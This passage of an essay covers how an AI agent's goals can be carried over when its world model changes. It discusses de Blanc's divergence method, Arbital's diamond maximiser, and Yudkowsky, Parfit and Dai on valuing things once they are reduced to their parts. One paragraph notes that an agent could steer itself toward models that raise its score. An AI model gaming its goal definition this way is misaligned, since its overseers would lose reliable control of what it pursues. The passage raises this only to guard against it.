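De Blanc wanted φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. If the models have the same structure, φ should match their states one to one, and if they have nearly the same structure, the match should be nearly one to one. He therefore added a second map, from old states to new ones. He wrote it φ⁻¹, but it need not be a true inverse, so I call it ψ here.

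With both maps, the agent can use either model in place of the other. For example, to predict what action x does to a state of the new model, it can translate the state with φ, apply the old model's T₀ˣ, and translate the result back with ψ. These steps combine into the matrix ψT₀ˣφ, which should be close to T₁ˣ. A₀φ should also be close to A₁, so that the agent expects the same observations from a new state as from its translation.

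De Blanc measured closeness by the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*. For two probability distributions p and q, it is

D(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/qᵢ).

This is zero if the distributions are identical, and it grows as q gives less probability to things that p makes likely. For two matrices, D is the total over their columns. The agent looks for the φ and ψ that minimise

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ‖ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁‖A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ‖φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀‖A₁ψ).

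The first two terms measure how well the old model imitates the new one, and the last two measure the reverse. (The formula printed in the paper puts a map on both sides of A₀ and A₁, which contradicts the paper's explanation and doesn't fit the sizes of the matrices.)

De Blanc imagined programmers translating the goal before they switch the agent on. They would write a utility function for one model they understand, and software would translate it into every other model the agent might come to believe.

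### Four cells that turn out to be five

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and it stays where it is if it walks into an end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its utility is 1 in the rightmost cell and 0 elsewhere. It then discovers the corridor has five cells.

De Blanc thought the agent should clearly go to the right end. One could make a strained case for the cell next to it, because the corridor is longer than expected, but any other answer would be counterintuitive.

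He searched for the maps by *hill climbing*, which starts from random values and keeps making small changes that reduce the sum. The search can stop at a pair of maps that no small change improves, even though a better pair exists, and his program found several such pairs. The table shows the φ from the best of ten runs. Its last column adds a second goal for comparison, which is to stand in the third of the four old cells.

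| New cell | Old cell, with probability | Utility if the goal is old cell 4 | Utility if the goal is old cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent should therefore go to the right end, as de Blanc expected. The near-even split of the middle cell does not affect this goal, because neither of the old cells it corresponds to had any value. The split does affect the second goal, which gives the middle cell about half of the full value.

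The map back, ψ, sends old cell 2 to new cell 2 with probability 0.715 and to the new middle cell with probability 0.270. It splits old cell 3 in much the same way between new cell 4 and the middle cell. If ψ left out the middle cell, the old model would assign zero probability to the agent arriving there. Since the agent does sometimes arrive there, the divergence would be infinite.

Even the best pair predicts the middle of the corridor poorly. Suppose the agent moves right from the new middle cell to new cell 4. When this move is translated through the old model, the agent starts in old cell 2 or 3, moves to old cell 3 or 4, and ends up in new cell 4 with a probability of only 0.36. This one column adds log₂(1/0.36), or about 1.5 bits, to the sum. De Blanc remarks that translating a state to the other model and back nearly recovers the original information. This is true of the two ends,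 but the new middle cell comes back as itself only 28 per cent of the time, and otherwise nearly always as one of its neighbours.

In an online discussion of Peter de Blanc's paper *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, one commenter asked why he had chosen this divergence, which is not symmetric. The choice matters because a measure that allowed zeros might have led to a different pair of maps. Another commenter thought it was premature to look for specific algorithms because changing ontologies raises so many hard philosophical problems. De Blanc called the method ad hoc and hoped that others would find better ones. He also said that it is not practical for large models. A model with just 30 parts, each in one of two conditions, has about a billion states, and each of its transition matrices has about 10¹⁸ entries.

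### A goal that has lost its object

The columns of φ always add up to 1, so every new state gets a utility, however badly the two models match. Suppose the agent learns instead that there is no corridor. It has never moved, and a faulty sensor has been showing it the three possible views at random, each a third of the time. The new model then has a single state. The sum is smallest when φ spreads that state almost evenly over the four old cells, with a probability of 7/27 for each end and 13/54 for each of the other two. The state therefore gets a utility of 7/27, or about 0.26, which is higher than the utility of standing in the middle of a real corridor.

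The divergence does reflect the poor match, at about 22 bits compared with about 10 for the five-cell corridor. But de Blanc sets no limit on the divergence, and the totals are hard to compare because larger models have more columns to add up.

A limit would not be enough, because a goal can lose its object even when the two models match perfectly. Pärnpuu discusses "warrantless goals", such as finding the sister of someone who has no sister. Suppose an agent with this goal believes that the woman next door is the sister, and then learns that she is only a neighbour. If it still expects to see the same things whenever it goes next door, its old and new models have the same structure. The divergence between them is zero because the names of the states don't count, so the translated goal gives the neighbour the utility that the old one gave the sister.

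The same procedure gives the right result in the sickroom, because the servant's phlogiston and oxygen models both predict that opening the window will help. Since the match is perfect in both cases, the agent needs other information, such as what the person wanted, to know that fresh air is acceptable but a neighbour isn't.

### Two states that behave alike

The method can also fail when the goal does have an object. Suppose an agent has a sealed case containing either a diamond or a glass copy, and it values only the diamond. It can keep the stone or swap it for the other one, but it can't observe anything that tells the two apart. The agent then adopts a new model that also has two states, one for each stone.

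The divergence is zero if φ and ψ match diamond with diamond and glass with glass. It is also zero if they swap the two stones, because keeping and exchanging work the same way for both. Under the first pair of maps, the agent's goal is to hold the diamond, and under the second it is to hold the glass. With hill climbing, the pair the agent ends up with would depend on the random starting values.

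*Extension & Universality* suggests that the best decision in the old model should remain the best in the new one under the map with the least divergence, but it does not make this claim precise. The stones are a counterexample to any simple version of it, because one of the two perfect maps reverses the best decision.

More evidence would help: if the agent could scratch the stone, the swapped map would predict the wrong result and the divergence would become infinite. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* studies agents that can't perceive their reward directly but can estimate it by an experiment, which may have drawbacks. The sealed stones don't allow such an experiment, since by assumption none can distinguish them.

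A mistake of this kind would be hard for people to notice. Pärnpuu reproduces a 2011 list in which the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong ranked the dangers of what an ontological crisis might do to an AI's utility function. Armstrong rated the danger as low if the crisis leaves the AI unable to influence its utility at all, and highest if it adds a lot of noise to the utility function, because people would struggle to detect the change.

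### The diamond maximiser

De Blanc could write out both of his models in full, but nobody has seen the later models of Arbital's *diamond maximiser*. This hypothetical agent turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond, measured by the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. The goal seems exactly defined, so any remaining difficulty should come from connecting that definition to the agent's world model, although some critics think it comes from writing the goal by hand. The example removes other complications by assuming that the agent has unlimited computing power, runs on a processor separate from the rest of the world, and meets no agents like itself.

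The programmers may not know what diamond ultimately consists of. They can say that a carbon atom has six protons in its nucleus and that protons consist of quarks, but physicists may yet find something beneath quarks. Even if they had a complete theory of physics, the programmers might not know how the agent's model represents diamond.

The difficulty of finding the representation is clearest in AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every program that might be producing its observations and rewards from its actions, and relies most on those that have predicted well. One of these programs might contain a model of the world accurate down to the atom, but because it could be any program, nobody can write a general rule for counting the diamonds in that model.

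### An agent that can only imagine atoms

Arbital then supposes that the programmers have solved the problem of representation by having their agent, AIXI-atomic, consider only universes made of classical atoms. Like physicists in 1900, the programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei. In each hypothesis, an atom has a type number, which is 6 for carbon, and a list of the atoms bonded to it. The utility function counts the type-6 atoms whose lists contain exactly four other type-6 atoms. It works for any future the agent can consider.

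In Arbital's scenario, the programmers give the agent some help. Classical physics gets even some everyday phenomena wrong, so they add special rules to cover everything they have observed. They also tell the agent how light reaching its camera in a simulated universe becomes camera data.

The agent then sees the results of experiments in nuclear and quantum physics. A person would conclude that atoms have parts, but none of the agent's hypotheses allows this. The simplest hypothesis that fits the results is that a giant computer, itself made of classical atoms, is simulating quantum physics and sending the results to the camera. The agent therefore tries to increase the amount of diamond in the universe outside the simulation. According to Arbital, it is not obvious what the agent would do, but it would have no reason to make the kind of diamonds its programmers wanted.

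One can describe the same agent as caring only about carbon atoms that have no parts. The expected utility of an action a is

Σₕ P(h) U(h, a),

where h is a hypothesis about the universe, P(h) its probability and U(h, a) the utility of the action if h is true. AIXI-atomic gives every quantum universe a probability of zero. Another agent might believe in quantum universes but give them all the same utility, whatever it does there. In either case, quantum universes have no influence on the choice of action. The second agent could be 99.9999 per cent sure that it lives in one and still destroy every diamond on Earth for a slightly better chance of making diamond in a universe of classical atoms.

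AIXI-atomic never has an ontological crisis in de Blanc's sense, because its ontology can't change and its utility function is always defined. It still fails, but in its beliefs rather than its goal. The programmers wanted the agent to adopt nuclear physics and count nuclei with six protons instead. Arbital calls this step *utility rebinding* and says that nobody has proposed even a candidate formula for it. De Blanc's formula is arguably one, but only for small models whose states someone can list.

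### Finding diamond in the new model

One proposal, Arbital's structural description, resembles Lewis's definitions. The agent searches each new model for units with the right parts and bonds. The description must specify how many parts each unit has, because silicon atoms also bond to four neighbours in a tetrahedron. Requiring an exact number of neutrons, though, would exclude the roughly one per cent of natural carbon atoms that have an extra one.

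Unlike de Blanc's procedure, a search can find nothing, from which the agent can learn that its goal may no longer refer to anything, although the description could also have been wrong. The search can also find several candidates, and then the agent at least knows that its goal is ambiguous.

Repeating the search after every change of model is risky if the agent's score depends on the result, because the agent then has a reason to steer itself towards a model in which the search finds more. Arbital's proposal is therefore that the agent should treat the boundaries of "diamond" as a fact about the past that its actions can't change.

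The other proposal is to give the agent a model with several levels. A realistic agent could not track every atom anyway, so it would think about wings when designing an aircraft, atoms when doing chemistry and nuclei when building a reactor. If its goal referred to the level at which diamonds appear, a discovery about quarks would change only the levels below it. But the agent might also find a more efficient way to represent diamonds themselves, and Arbital expects this to happen long before the agent discovers new physics. The goal would then need rebinding even though the agent's physics had not changed.

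When Arbital's entry was written, its contributors knew of no way to do probability theory with such models, even with unlimited computing power. They suggested starting with a two-level model of a simple device such as a half adder, a circuit that adds two binary digits. The upper level would describe the addition, and the lower level would describe the parts that carry it out. The agent should be able to leave most of the lower level blank and should learn both levels from evidence.

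### Formal work since

Later work doesn't supply a general formula for rebinding, but it does address some of these gaps. *Technical model refinement formalism* describes how an agent could recognise that a goal has no unique translation. Suppose q maps some of the situations in a new model onto the situations in the old one, and R is the old reward function. A new reward function R* is a *refactoring* of R if

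R*(e) = R(q(e))

for every new situation e that q covers. If there isn't exactly one natural refactoring, the change of model *splinters* the reward.

For example, suppose the agent in the warm room has only known rooms in which the air and walls have the same temperature, and its reward is 1 at 20 °C or above. Its new model gives the air and walls separate temperatures. The agent could now apply the threshold to the air, to the walls or to their average. All three options match the old reward whenever the two temperatures are equal. In the room with cold walls (air at 22 °C, walls at 14 °C), using the air temperature gives 1 and the other two options give 0, so the reward has splintered.

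This improves on a method that always returns an answer. But the verdict depends on what counts as "natural", which the formalism doesn't specify, and without that restriction there are nearly always countless refactorings. *How toy models of ontology changes can be misleading* argues that no method can remove this freedom, because preferences stated in one model's low-level terms don't determine preferences in another. A method that gives a single answer must have added an assumption, which in de Blanc's case is that the best translation is the one with the least divergence. The post suggests that richer models can help, for instance when the agent makes diamonds as part of a larger goal. *Generalised models* extends the formalism to theories that agree only approximately, such as Newtonian mechanics and relativity, and measures how far they are from corresponding exactly.

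*Abstracting Causal Models* (2018) compares definitions of when one causal model is an abstraction of another. The basic idea is that intervening in the detailed model and then summarising the result should give the same answer as making the corresponding intervention in the coarse model. This is like the meshing condition for the gas in the box, with actions added.

The condition fails if one coarse action covers detailed actions with different effects. An agent can raise the average temperature of a room to 20 °C by heating mainly the air or mainly the walls, but the room will stay warm longer if the walls are warm. "Set the temperature to 20 °C" therefore has no single effect on the temperature an hour later. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2025) extends the definition to such cases, so that causal questions still have well-defined answers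 at the upper level. An agent with a goal about comfort would still need the lower level to choose between heating the air and heating the walls.

Two papers apply causal abstraction to repeated choices between actions with unknown payoffs. *Causally Abstracted Multi-armed Bandits* (2024) transfers what an agent has learned in a detailed model to a coarse one. *Using causal abstractions to accelerate decision-making in complex bandit problems* (2025) uses a coarse model that is quick to run to guide the search in a detailed model that is slow to run. In both papers, each model already includes the outcome that counts as the reward, so the methods translate knowledge about how to reach a goal but don't translate the goal itself.

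*Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to the language that Arbital wanted. Ordinary causal graphs work best when all the variables are at one level, and they handle temperature awkwardly if they also include the particle velocities that determine it. A factored space model starts from a set of independent factors and treats every variable, at any level, as a function of some of them. If two dice are the factors, the number on the first die depends on one factor and their total depends on both. Two variables are *structurally independent* if they have no factor in common. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that this is true exactly when the variables are statistically independent whatever probabilities the factors have. An agent could use such a model to represent both diamonds and atoms, but it would still need a way to find the diamonds after the factors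 changed.

*Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, by Kosoy and Appel, lets the kinds of physical state differ from one hypothesis to another, but all the hypotheses share a list of computations. An operation called the *bridge transform* determines, roughly, which of these computations each physical universe carries out. The agent's goal refers to the computations, so a new theory of physics leaves the terms of the goal unchanged. The original version could not express a preference that some computation should not run. *Non-monotonic infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2025) removes this restriction. The approach might suit a goal about minds, if minds are computations, but not a goal about diamonds, which are not computations.

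Some working systems now change their ontology as they learn. *OPINE-World* (2026) describes an agent for ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar computer games with no instructions. The agent records what each action does to each type of object in each context. The games are deterministic, so if the same action on the same type of object has different effects, the model must be missing a distinction. The agent then revises its list of objects and properties, its rules for how they change and its model of the reward. Each game has its own condition for winning, so the agent can replace a wrong guess about that condition and doesn't have to preserve an earlier goal. An agent told to make diamonds has no such condition to check its translation against.

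## Whether to go on valuing what has been reduced

Suppose an agent has a reliable translation, such as T(s) for the warm room. It can calculate how warm any arrangement of particles is, but it could still ask why it should care about warmth now that it knows what warmth consists of. People ask this kind of question about happiness, free will and death, although an agent that maximises a fixed utility function would never ask it.

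### Rescuing the utility function

In the Arbital entry that introduced the warmth example, AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposes that if something we value turns out to consist of parts, we should by default value those parts, arranged in that way, as we valued the whole. He calls this *rescuing the utility function*. It is modelled on "saving the phenomena", an old rule in astronomy that a new theory of the heavens must still predict that the Sun rises each morning. Likewise, someone who preferred a warm summer to a cold winter should still prefer it after learning what heat is. The proposal concerns what people should value, not what they will value, and other considerations can override the default.

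In his example, people value warmth for its own sake. They want the world to be warm, not just to feel warm themselves, as most of us want our friends to be happy and not only to seem so. Scientists then propose that heat is disordered motion. People picture fast-moving particles, feel no warmth from the picture and reject the theory. When the evidence becomes overwhelming, they despair because the universe seems to contain no heat.

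Yudkowsky thinks these people misread their own feelings. Human emotions respond to the mind's built-in picture of the world, in which warmth is a simple property. They don't respond to a picture of tiny billiard balls learned at school, and wouldn't even if heat were exactly those billiard balls. The missing feeling is therefore due to how human minds work and isn't evidence about heat. His remedy is to make a habit of imagining warmth whenever one imagines particles in disordered motion. He doesn't regard this as self-deception, because the moving particles are the heat.

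The despair also depends on the premise that only basic properties are worth valuing, which doesn't come from physics. Yudkowsky argues that people who despair on saying "There is really no such thing as heat" are making this value judgment as well as a claim about physics. The judgment is strange because it makes the worth of everything depend on whether the lowest level of physics happens to match the way human brains picture the world. People don't apply it to socks, which they value even though they know socks are made of woven threads.

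Socks and warmth are easy cases because we can see how they arise from their parts. We can easily imagine fast molecules breaking up an ice cube, but nobody can yet picture how firing neurons make up happiness, so an instruction to value certain patterns of firing can feel arbitrary. Yudkowsky thinks the principle still applies. In such cases, he suggests asking what we would think if we had always known the truth and nobody had told us to be upset about it. A child who had ordinary feelings about warmth and grew up with molecular theory would presumably still like warm things.

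This test favours whatever people get used to. Children who grow up on a farm often take slaughter for granted, while an adult who sees it for the first time may stop eating meat. It isn't obvious that the children's response is better.

### Three agents

In Arbital's example, two agents accept the same physics, but one values disordered motion and the other is indifferent to warmth. Neither feels any inner conflict. Yudkowsky adds a third, confused agent, which still has its old feelings about warmth, doesn't know what to attach them to, and wants to end the conflict. Most people are in this state when they have just heard disturbing news about what something consists of.

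The confused agent could resolve its conflict by becoming like either of the others. The indifferent agent doesn't value warmth and doesn't want to, so it would be no more persuaded by an argument for heat than most humans would be by an argument for paperclips. The agent that values physical heat is equally unpersuaded by arguments for giving up that value. Yudkowsky concedes that a desire for consistency therefore doesn't determine which of them the confused agent should become.

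He appeals instead to the feelings that the confused agent still has. He argues that it doesn't seem sensible to become an agent whose utility function is zero everywhere. This is persuasive if all the agent's values are at risk together. But an agent that stops valuing warmth and still values friendship and music doesn't have such a utility function. To defend valuing warmth with this argument, one would have to show that the reason for dropping it also counts against valuing friendship and music.

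Yudkowsky also admits that his argument is circular. He says that we *should* rescue our values, but many people take rightness to be a basic feature of the universe, so "should" needs rescuing too. He thinks that a confused person can use the rough concept to decide in favour of the rescue, and will still endorse that decision once the concept is clearer. This shows that the position is stable, but it gives no reason to prefer rescue to indifference, because an agent that has dropped its values won't object to having dropped them.

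People can't rewrite their emotions, and Yudkowsky suggests this may be lucky. Someone who decides it would be ideal not to care about warmth will still have the old feelings and may change their mind. An AI that could edit its own goals would not have that protection.

### Going back to before a mistaken theory

Some values depend on a theory that turns out to be false. Suppose someone who likes warmth learns the caloric theory, which treats heat as a weightless fluid, and concludes that the fluid makes warmth good. Physicists then show that the fluid doesn't exist. The person could stop caring about warmth, or could find whatever most resembles caloric, perhaps electricity, and value that instead. Yudkowsky prefers to go back to the feeling that came before the theory and attach it to what heat really is.

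A person faces the same choice if they believe that "good" means "what God wants" and then stop believing in God. They could despair, look for the nearest thing to a God and obey that, or return to the moral feelings that made the theory attractive and rethink what those feelings imply. All three options are consistent. Yudkowsky expects a confused person to find the last option most appealing, because it departs least from their original feelings.

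An agent can return to an earlier value only if it had one. Yudkowsky imagines aliens born with a feeling that whatever their Hive Queen commands is right, because she knows everything. If they learn that she doesn't, they have no earlier feeling to return to. They might decide to obey queens who know a great deal, or try to build one who knows as much as possible.

A theory can also be worth keeping when it doesn't rest on a factual mistake. Yudkowsky's example is Alice, who believes strongly in private property, based on ordinary feelings about ownership and reward and on true facts about the economies of East and West Germany. She then learns that property consists of atoms and that her body constantly exchanges atoms with the air. She could start again from her feelings, but nothing she has learned undermines the reasoning that led her to the theory, so she could equally well keep it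 and say that she owns a changing collection of atoms.

Yudkowsky leaves open which explicit moral theories an AI should preserve when it works out what someone would want if they knew more. The AI might preserve every theory it can without an enormous stretch, be sceptical of theories that people reached by fragile reasoning, or discard all theories and start from feelings alone.

Preserving people's explicit moral theories is a way of respecting them, since a person would hardly feel helped if an AI threw out a cherished principle that contained no factual error. Yudkowsky describes, without endorsing, the opposing argument that most such theories are incoherent, evil or both, so an AI that preserved them all might reach no sensible result. But discarding them could also lose a great deal. Babies aren't born believing that all thinking beings have rights, and Christian beliefs about equal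 souls helped turn people against slavery. If those beliefs were false, an AI that returned people to the values they held before adopting them could also remove their objection to slavery.

That example counts against any simple rule of rewinding, because a value that first arose from a mistake may now have other support. The suffering of slaves, for instance, is a reason to oppose slavery even if the opposition began with a mistake. An agent would need to ask what supports the value now, as well as where it came from.

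Yudkowsky considers letting one person look at the results of each method of extrapolation and reject any method whose results horrify them. He also raises the objection that ancient Greeks might have recoiled from a future that cared so little for a glorious death in battle.

### Whether personal identity matters less than it seemed

The philosopher Derek Parfit (1995), in *The Unimportance of Identity*, argues that learning what something consists in can be a reason to care about it less. He applies this to the fact that someone tomorrow will be you. He holds that being the same person over time just consists in physical continuity, psychological continuity (links such as memory, intention and character), or both. Many people feel that it must instead be a simple, all-or-nothing fact, as it would be if each person had an indivisible soul, but Parfit thinks we have no good evidence for souls.

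His argument has two premises:

1. Personal identity consists entirely in facts about bodies and minds.
2. When a fact consists entirely in others, nothing but those others can matter.

It follows that personal identity doesn't matter in itself.

For example, suppose every cell in Parfit's brain has a defect that will eventually kill him, and surgeons can replace the cells with healthy copies. They could do this in a hundred operations, each replacing a hundredth of the brain. Or they could take out all the old parts before putting in any new ones. On one common view of identity, his brain survives the first method, as a ship survives having its planks replaced a few at a time, but ceases to exist with the second, and the person who wakes up is someone else.

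That person would have the same new cells and the same apparent memories in either case. The two methods differ only in the order in which the surgeons work. Anyone who thinks that identity is what matters should treat the order as a matter of life and death, and perhaps spend all their savings to get the gradual method. Parfit thinks the order is trivial in itself. Since his ceasing to exist would consist only in this difference in order, he concludes that it would be trivial too.

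Parfit thinks that psychological links are most of what matters, and that even they matter less than people believe identity does. Some of these links weaken with time. Bělohrad (2014) explains in *Can We Do Without a Metaphysical Theory of Personal Identity in Practice?* that, on this view, a carefree teenager who has little in common with the grumpy old man he will become might not be irrational to care little about him. People might also be less responsible for what they did long ago.

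In *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters*, Steuwer (2020) doubts that concern should fade in this way. Suppose you learn that you will develop Alzheimer's disease, lose most of your memories, and then be tortured. Steuwer thinks you should be as horrified as you would be if you were going to keep them. We strongly want not to change like that, but it doesn't follow that we should care less about ourselves once we have changed. Similarly, parents may hope for a successful child without loving an unsuccessful one less.

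Parfit ends by describing his own death in the terms of his theory. After a certain time, no experiences will have the right connections to his brain or to his present experiences. Described this way, he writes, "my death seems to disappear". Yudkowsky's reply to people who found no warmth in a picture of billiard balls applies here too, since human emotions may not respond to that description, whatever it describes. Parfit's case therefore has to rest on his two premises.

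### The argument from above

The philosopher Mark Johnston accepts that small physical differences may not matter in themselves, but denies that this makes them unimportant. In his view, if your survival matters, then the facts it consists in matter for that reason. The order in which the surgeons work would matter because your life depended on it. Johnston calls this an *argument from above*, and Parfit's an *argument from below*.

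Kowalczyk's *Johnston versus Johnston* (2022) draws a parallel with pain. Suppose pain turns out to be the firing of C-fibres, a type of nerve fibre. A-delta fibres are similar but slightly thicker, because they have an insulating sheath. Nobody cares about the sheath for its own sake, but if its absence made the difference between pain and no pain, we would conclude that it mattered.

Johnston also argues that Parfit's second premise would leave nothing of value. If materialism is true, all facts consist in facts about fundamental particles. The path of an electron doesn't matter in itself, so by the second premise nothing that consists in the paths of particles could matter either, including every friendship and every pain. Johnston rejects the premise because he finds this absurd. *Parfitian or Buddhist Reductionism*, a defence of a view close to Parfit's, reports his alternative, that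 a whole can have value beyond that of its parts. It gives the example of a painting, which can be valuable for its own sake although its paint and canvas are not.

Johnston's wider position, which he calls *minimalism*, is that practices such as planning for one's future don't get their justification from metaphysics. People who plan for old age may tend to believe in a soul, but their planning doesn't depend on that belief. Bělohrad describes Johnston as holding that such concerns are justified on the face of it, so anyone who wants to revise them has to give a reason.

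The philosopher Christine Korsgaard gives a more positive justification that also doesn't rely on a deep metaphysical fact. She argues that a person has one body to act with and can't carry out plans that take years without identifying with the one who will complete them. Caring about your future is therefore part of being an agent. Bělohrad objects that many people have no plans that span their whole lives, so this wouldn't give the teenager a reason to care about the old man. He concludes that a metaphysical theory may still be useful where practice doesn't settle the question.

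### Parfit's answer to Johnston

Parfit replies that he meant the second premise to apply only where one fact consists in others because of a conceptual link, so that someone who knew the lower-level facts and understood the words could work out the rest. If you already know that several trees are growing together on a hill and someone tells you that the hill has a copse, you learn only what people call such a group of trees.

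Parfit thinks personal identity is like the copse. Once you know exactly what will happen to your brain, body and memories, the only remaining question is whether to call the resulting person "you". He thinks anyone who treats that question as important cares more about language than about reality. He compares two questions about pain. If he asks a doctor whether a treatment will hurt, he wants to know what will happen. But if he already knows that he will be seasick on a Channel crossing, and asks whether seasickness counts as pain, the answer can't make the crossing any better or worse.

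Facts about particles aren't related to facts about people in this way. Someone who knew how every particle in a body moved and understood ordinary language still couldn't work out everything about the person without chemistry, biology and psychology. So Parfit's restricted premise doesn't imply that only particles matter.

Johnston answered in 2010 that reflecting on concepts can't establish what personal identity consists in. Parfit himself had written that strong evidence of reincarnation would have supported belief in something like a soul. *Parfitian or Buddhist Reductionism* concludes that Parfit's defence fails because the link between identity and the other facts isn't purely conceptual.

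That seems too quick, because Parfit limits his claim that the remaining questions are about language to people who have no false beliefs about what persons are. We need evidence to rule out souls, but once we have ruled them out, it is hard to say what someone who knew everything about the surgery would still need to find out. Johnston's stronger point is that caring about identity need not mean caring about a word. People often want to keep an original wedding ring rather than an exact copy. Being the original may consist only in the history of some gold, which few people would care about for its own sake. Parfit would have to call this preference irrational or explain why a ring's history can matter when a brain's can't.

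Parfit's restriction also limits how far his argument applies to warmth. Nagel denied that the link between temperature and molecular energy follows from the meanings of words. If he was right, physicists who identified the two discovered something about the world rather than merely redescribing what they already knew. So Parfit could accept Yudkowsky's conclusion about warmth and still reject the same default for personal identity.

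*Parfitian or Buddhist Reductionism* takes a more radical position, based on the philosopher Mark Siderits's reading of Buddhist thought. On this view, no composite thing ultimately exists. Persons are useful fictions, and believing in them is justified because it reduces suffering. Painful and pleasant feelings are among the basic constituents of reality, so they can still matter, and Johnston's argument doesn't leave the world without value. Rights and special duties to friends are justified only indirectly. But this reply to Johnston works only if feelings are basic. If pain consists of brain events, which in turn consist of particles, then pain is composite too and, on this view, doesn't ultimately exist.

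### Whether the concern rests on a mistake

In Yudkowsky's terms, the dispute is over whether concern for one's own future is like a love of warmth, which people had before they had any theory of heat, or like a love of caloric, which makes no sense without the caloric theory. Johnston treats it as like the love of warmth. Parfit (1987), in *A Response*, holds that most people, perhaps unknowingly, have strong but false beliefs about identity, and that giving these up might change some of their emotions and moral principles.

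*My attitude towards death* (2022) applies this question to people who lost their fear of death after meditation, drugs or philosophical argument changed their idea of who they were. If the change mainly corrected a factual belief, many people's fear of death may be a mistake. If it mainly changed their values, death could be very bad for some people and mostly fine for others who are otherwise similar. The post describes both conclusions as a little strange and suggests there is no sharp line between the two kinds of change.

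Fear of death may not depend on believing that the self continues over time. *Death and the Self*, a 2018 study by the philosopher Shaun Nichols and colleagues, compared Tibetan Buddhist monks with lay Buddhists, Hindus and Westerners. The monks denied most strongly that the self continues, but they also reported the greatest fear of death. Parfit could reply that they accepted the doctrine without fully absorbing it, since he expected people to go on feeling as though it were false. Still, the result is what one would expect if fear of death came before any theory of the self, though it doesn't show that the fear is justified.

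### Ontological crises in humans

Yudkowsky hopes that a successful rescue will "add up to moral normality", with most of our old preferences intact. *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, by the computer engineer Wei Dai (2012), doubts that we can count on this. Dai imagines a robot that collects loose change around its owner's house. Its world model contains ordinary objects with shapes and colours, and its utility function takes lists of these objects as input. A prankster replaces the model with one based on modern particle physics. The utility function no longer gets the input it needs, and the robot crashes.

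Dai thinks humans use a model much like the robot's original one. It divides the world into oneself, other people and mere matter, and it attaches an amount of pain to a person like a label. A human can be selfish simply by treating the object labelled "self" differently from everything else. An agent that modelled only particles would need a detailed description of which particles made up itself before it could be selfish.

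People who learn physics continue to function because they keep their old model of the world, along with the values defined on it, and use physics for particular problems such as building a bridge. Dai calls this rather clever, since nobody then has to decide which patterns of particles count as pain. He doesn't expect it to work in a future where minds can merge or run as huge numbers of copies, because the old model has no clear place for such minds.

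The LessWrong Wiki gives losing faith in God as a clear human example, but to Dai it seems a mild case at most. Someone who stops believing in gods still pictures a familiar world of people and matter. Replacing those people with particles is a much larger change.

Dai also takes nihilism more seriously than Yudkowsky does. Evolution put the human world model together piecemeal, so there may be no principled way to translate the values defined on it into physics. Many people dislike moral arbitrariness and wouldn't accept a translation that someone had made up. One reader replied that the problem probably has too many solutions rather than too few, because many different goals defined in terms of particles would still have the robot collecting change in its old surroundings. That seems right, given how easily rewards splinter, but it doesn't quite answer Dai, because choosing one translation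 is arbitrary if nothing favours it over the others.

Our values may also have gaps before we translate them. In *Two More Decision Theory Problems for Humans*, Dai reports that his own apparent utility function returns "I don't know" for some situations, such as those with an unimaginably large number of people. In those situations, a rescue has no answer to preserve. He adds that some values may lie in habits, rules and social roles instead of judgments about outcomes. Someone who decides to judge actions only by their consequences could lose those values without noticing.

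### Dropping one value at a time

Soon after his post on ontological crises, Dai published *Beware Selective Nihilism*, which warns against giving up a value for a reason that would count equally against values we intend to keep. His example comes from an older essay by Yudkowsky, who argued that physics gives no meaning to the idea that a particle now is the same one as before. Yudkowsky concluded that people shouldn't worry about whether a copying process preserves their original atoms.

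Dai points out that most people seem to value both physical and psychological continuity. They would hesitate to enter a teleporter that destroyed their body and built a copy elsewhere, and they would also refuse to have their personality gradually replaced. Fundamental physics may contain no physical continuity of the kind they care about, but it doesn't contain pain or happiness either. Anyone who stops caring about physical continuity for that reason should, to be consistent, stop caring about pain and happiness too.

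Yudkowsky can answer part of this. Quantum mechanics treats an exchange of two electrons as making no physical difference, which goes further than leaving the identity of individual electrons off its list of basic properties. A wish to keep the very same electrons is therefore a wish for something that doesn't exist, like a wish for more caloric. But few people ever had that wish. They wanted to keep their bodies, and they wanted this long before anyone had heard of electrons. By Yudkowsky's own rule they should go back to that earlier wish, and an ordinary living body still satisfies it. The physics of electrons doesn't settle whether a teleporter would satisfy it.

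Parfit is less open to the charge, because he gives a reason meant to apply to identity but not to pain. He considers an injured insect that wriggles vigorously. He thinks that even if we knew everything about its nerves and behaviour, whether it was in great pain or felt nothing would be a real question, not a choice of words. One can doubt that he draws this distinction in the right place.

Dai recommends keeping all our apparent values until we better understand how to handle such crises. If we discard one wrongly and live without it for long enough, we may never recognise the mistake. This gives an agent that can rewrite its own goals a reason to stay confused for a while. While confused, it can still come to value physical heat or become indifferent to it, but once it has erased its feelings about warmth, it will have no reason to want them back.

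## What to do when one concept has several successors

An agent that still values diamond after learning what diamond consists of may find that its new model contains several things the word could mean. Benzer's work left biologists with three candidates for the old gene, relativity left two for Newtonian mass, and psychiatrists divided hysteria into narrower disorders. An everyday concept often combines features that go together in nearly every case people know, so nobody has to decide which of them matters. A deeper theory describes the features separately, predicts cases that have only some of them, and may show people how to produce such cases.

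### Carbon atoms with extra neutrons

Arbital considers what its diamond maximiser should do after discovering neutrons. Nearly all carbon atoms are carbon-12, which has six neutrons, but carbon-13 has seven and carbon-14 has eight. All three isotopes have six protons and form the same chemical bonds, so all three can make diamond. Carbon-14 is heavier than the others and radioactive, and half of it turns into nitrogen in about 5,700 years.

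Suppose that in the agent's old model every carbon atom had three features: it bonded like carbon, it weighed 12 atomic units, and it lasted for ever. The agent could now score each atom by

αB + βW + γL, with α + β + γ = 1,

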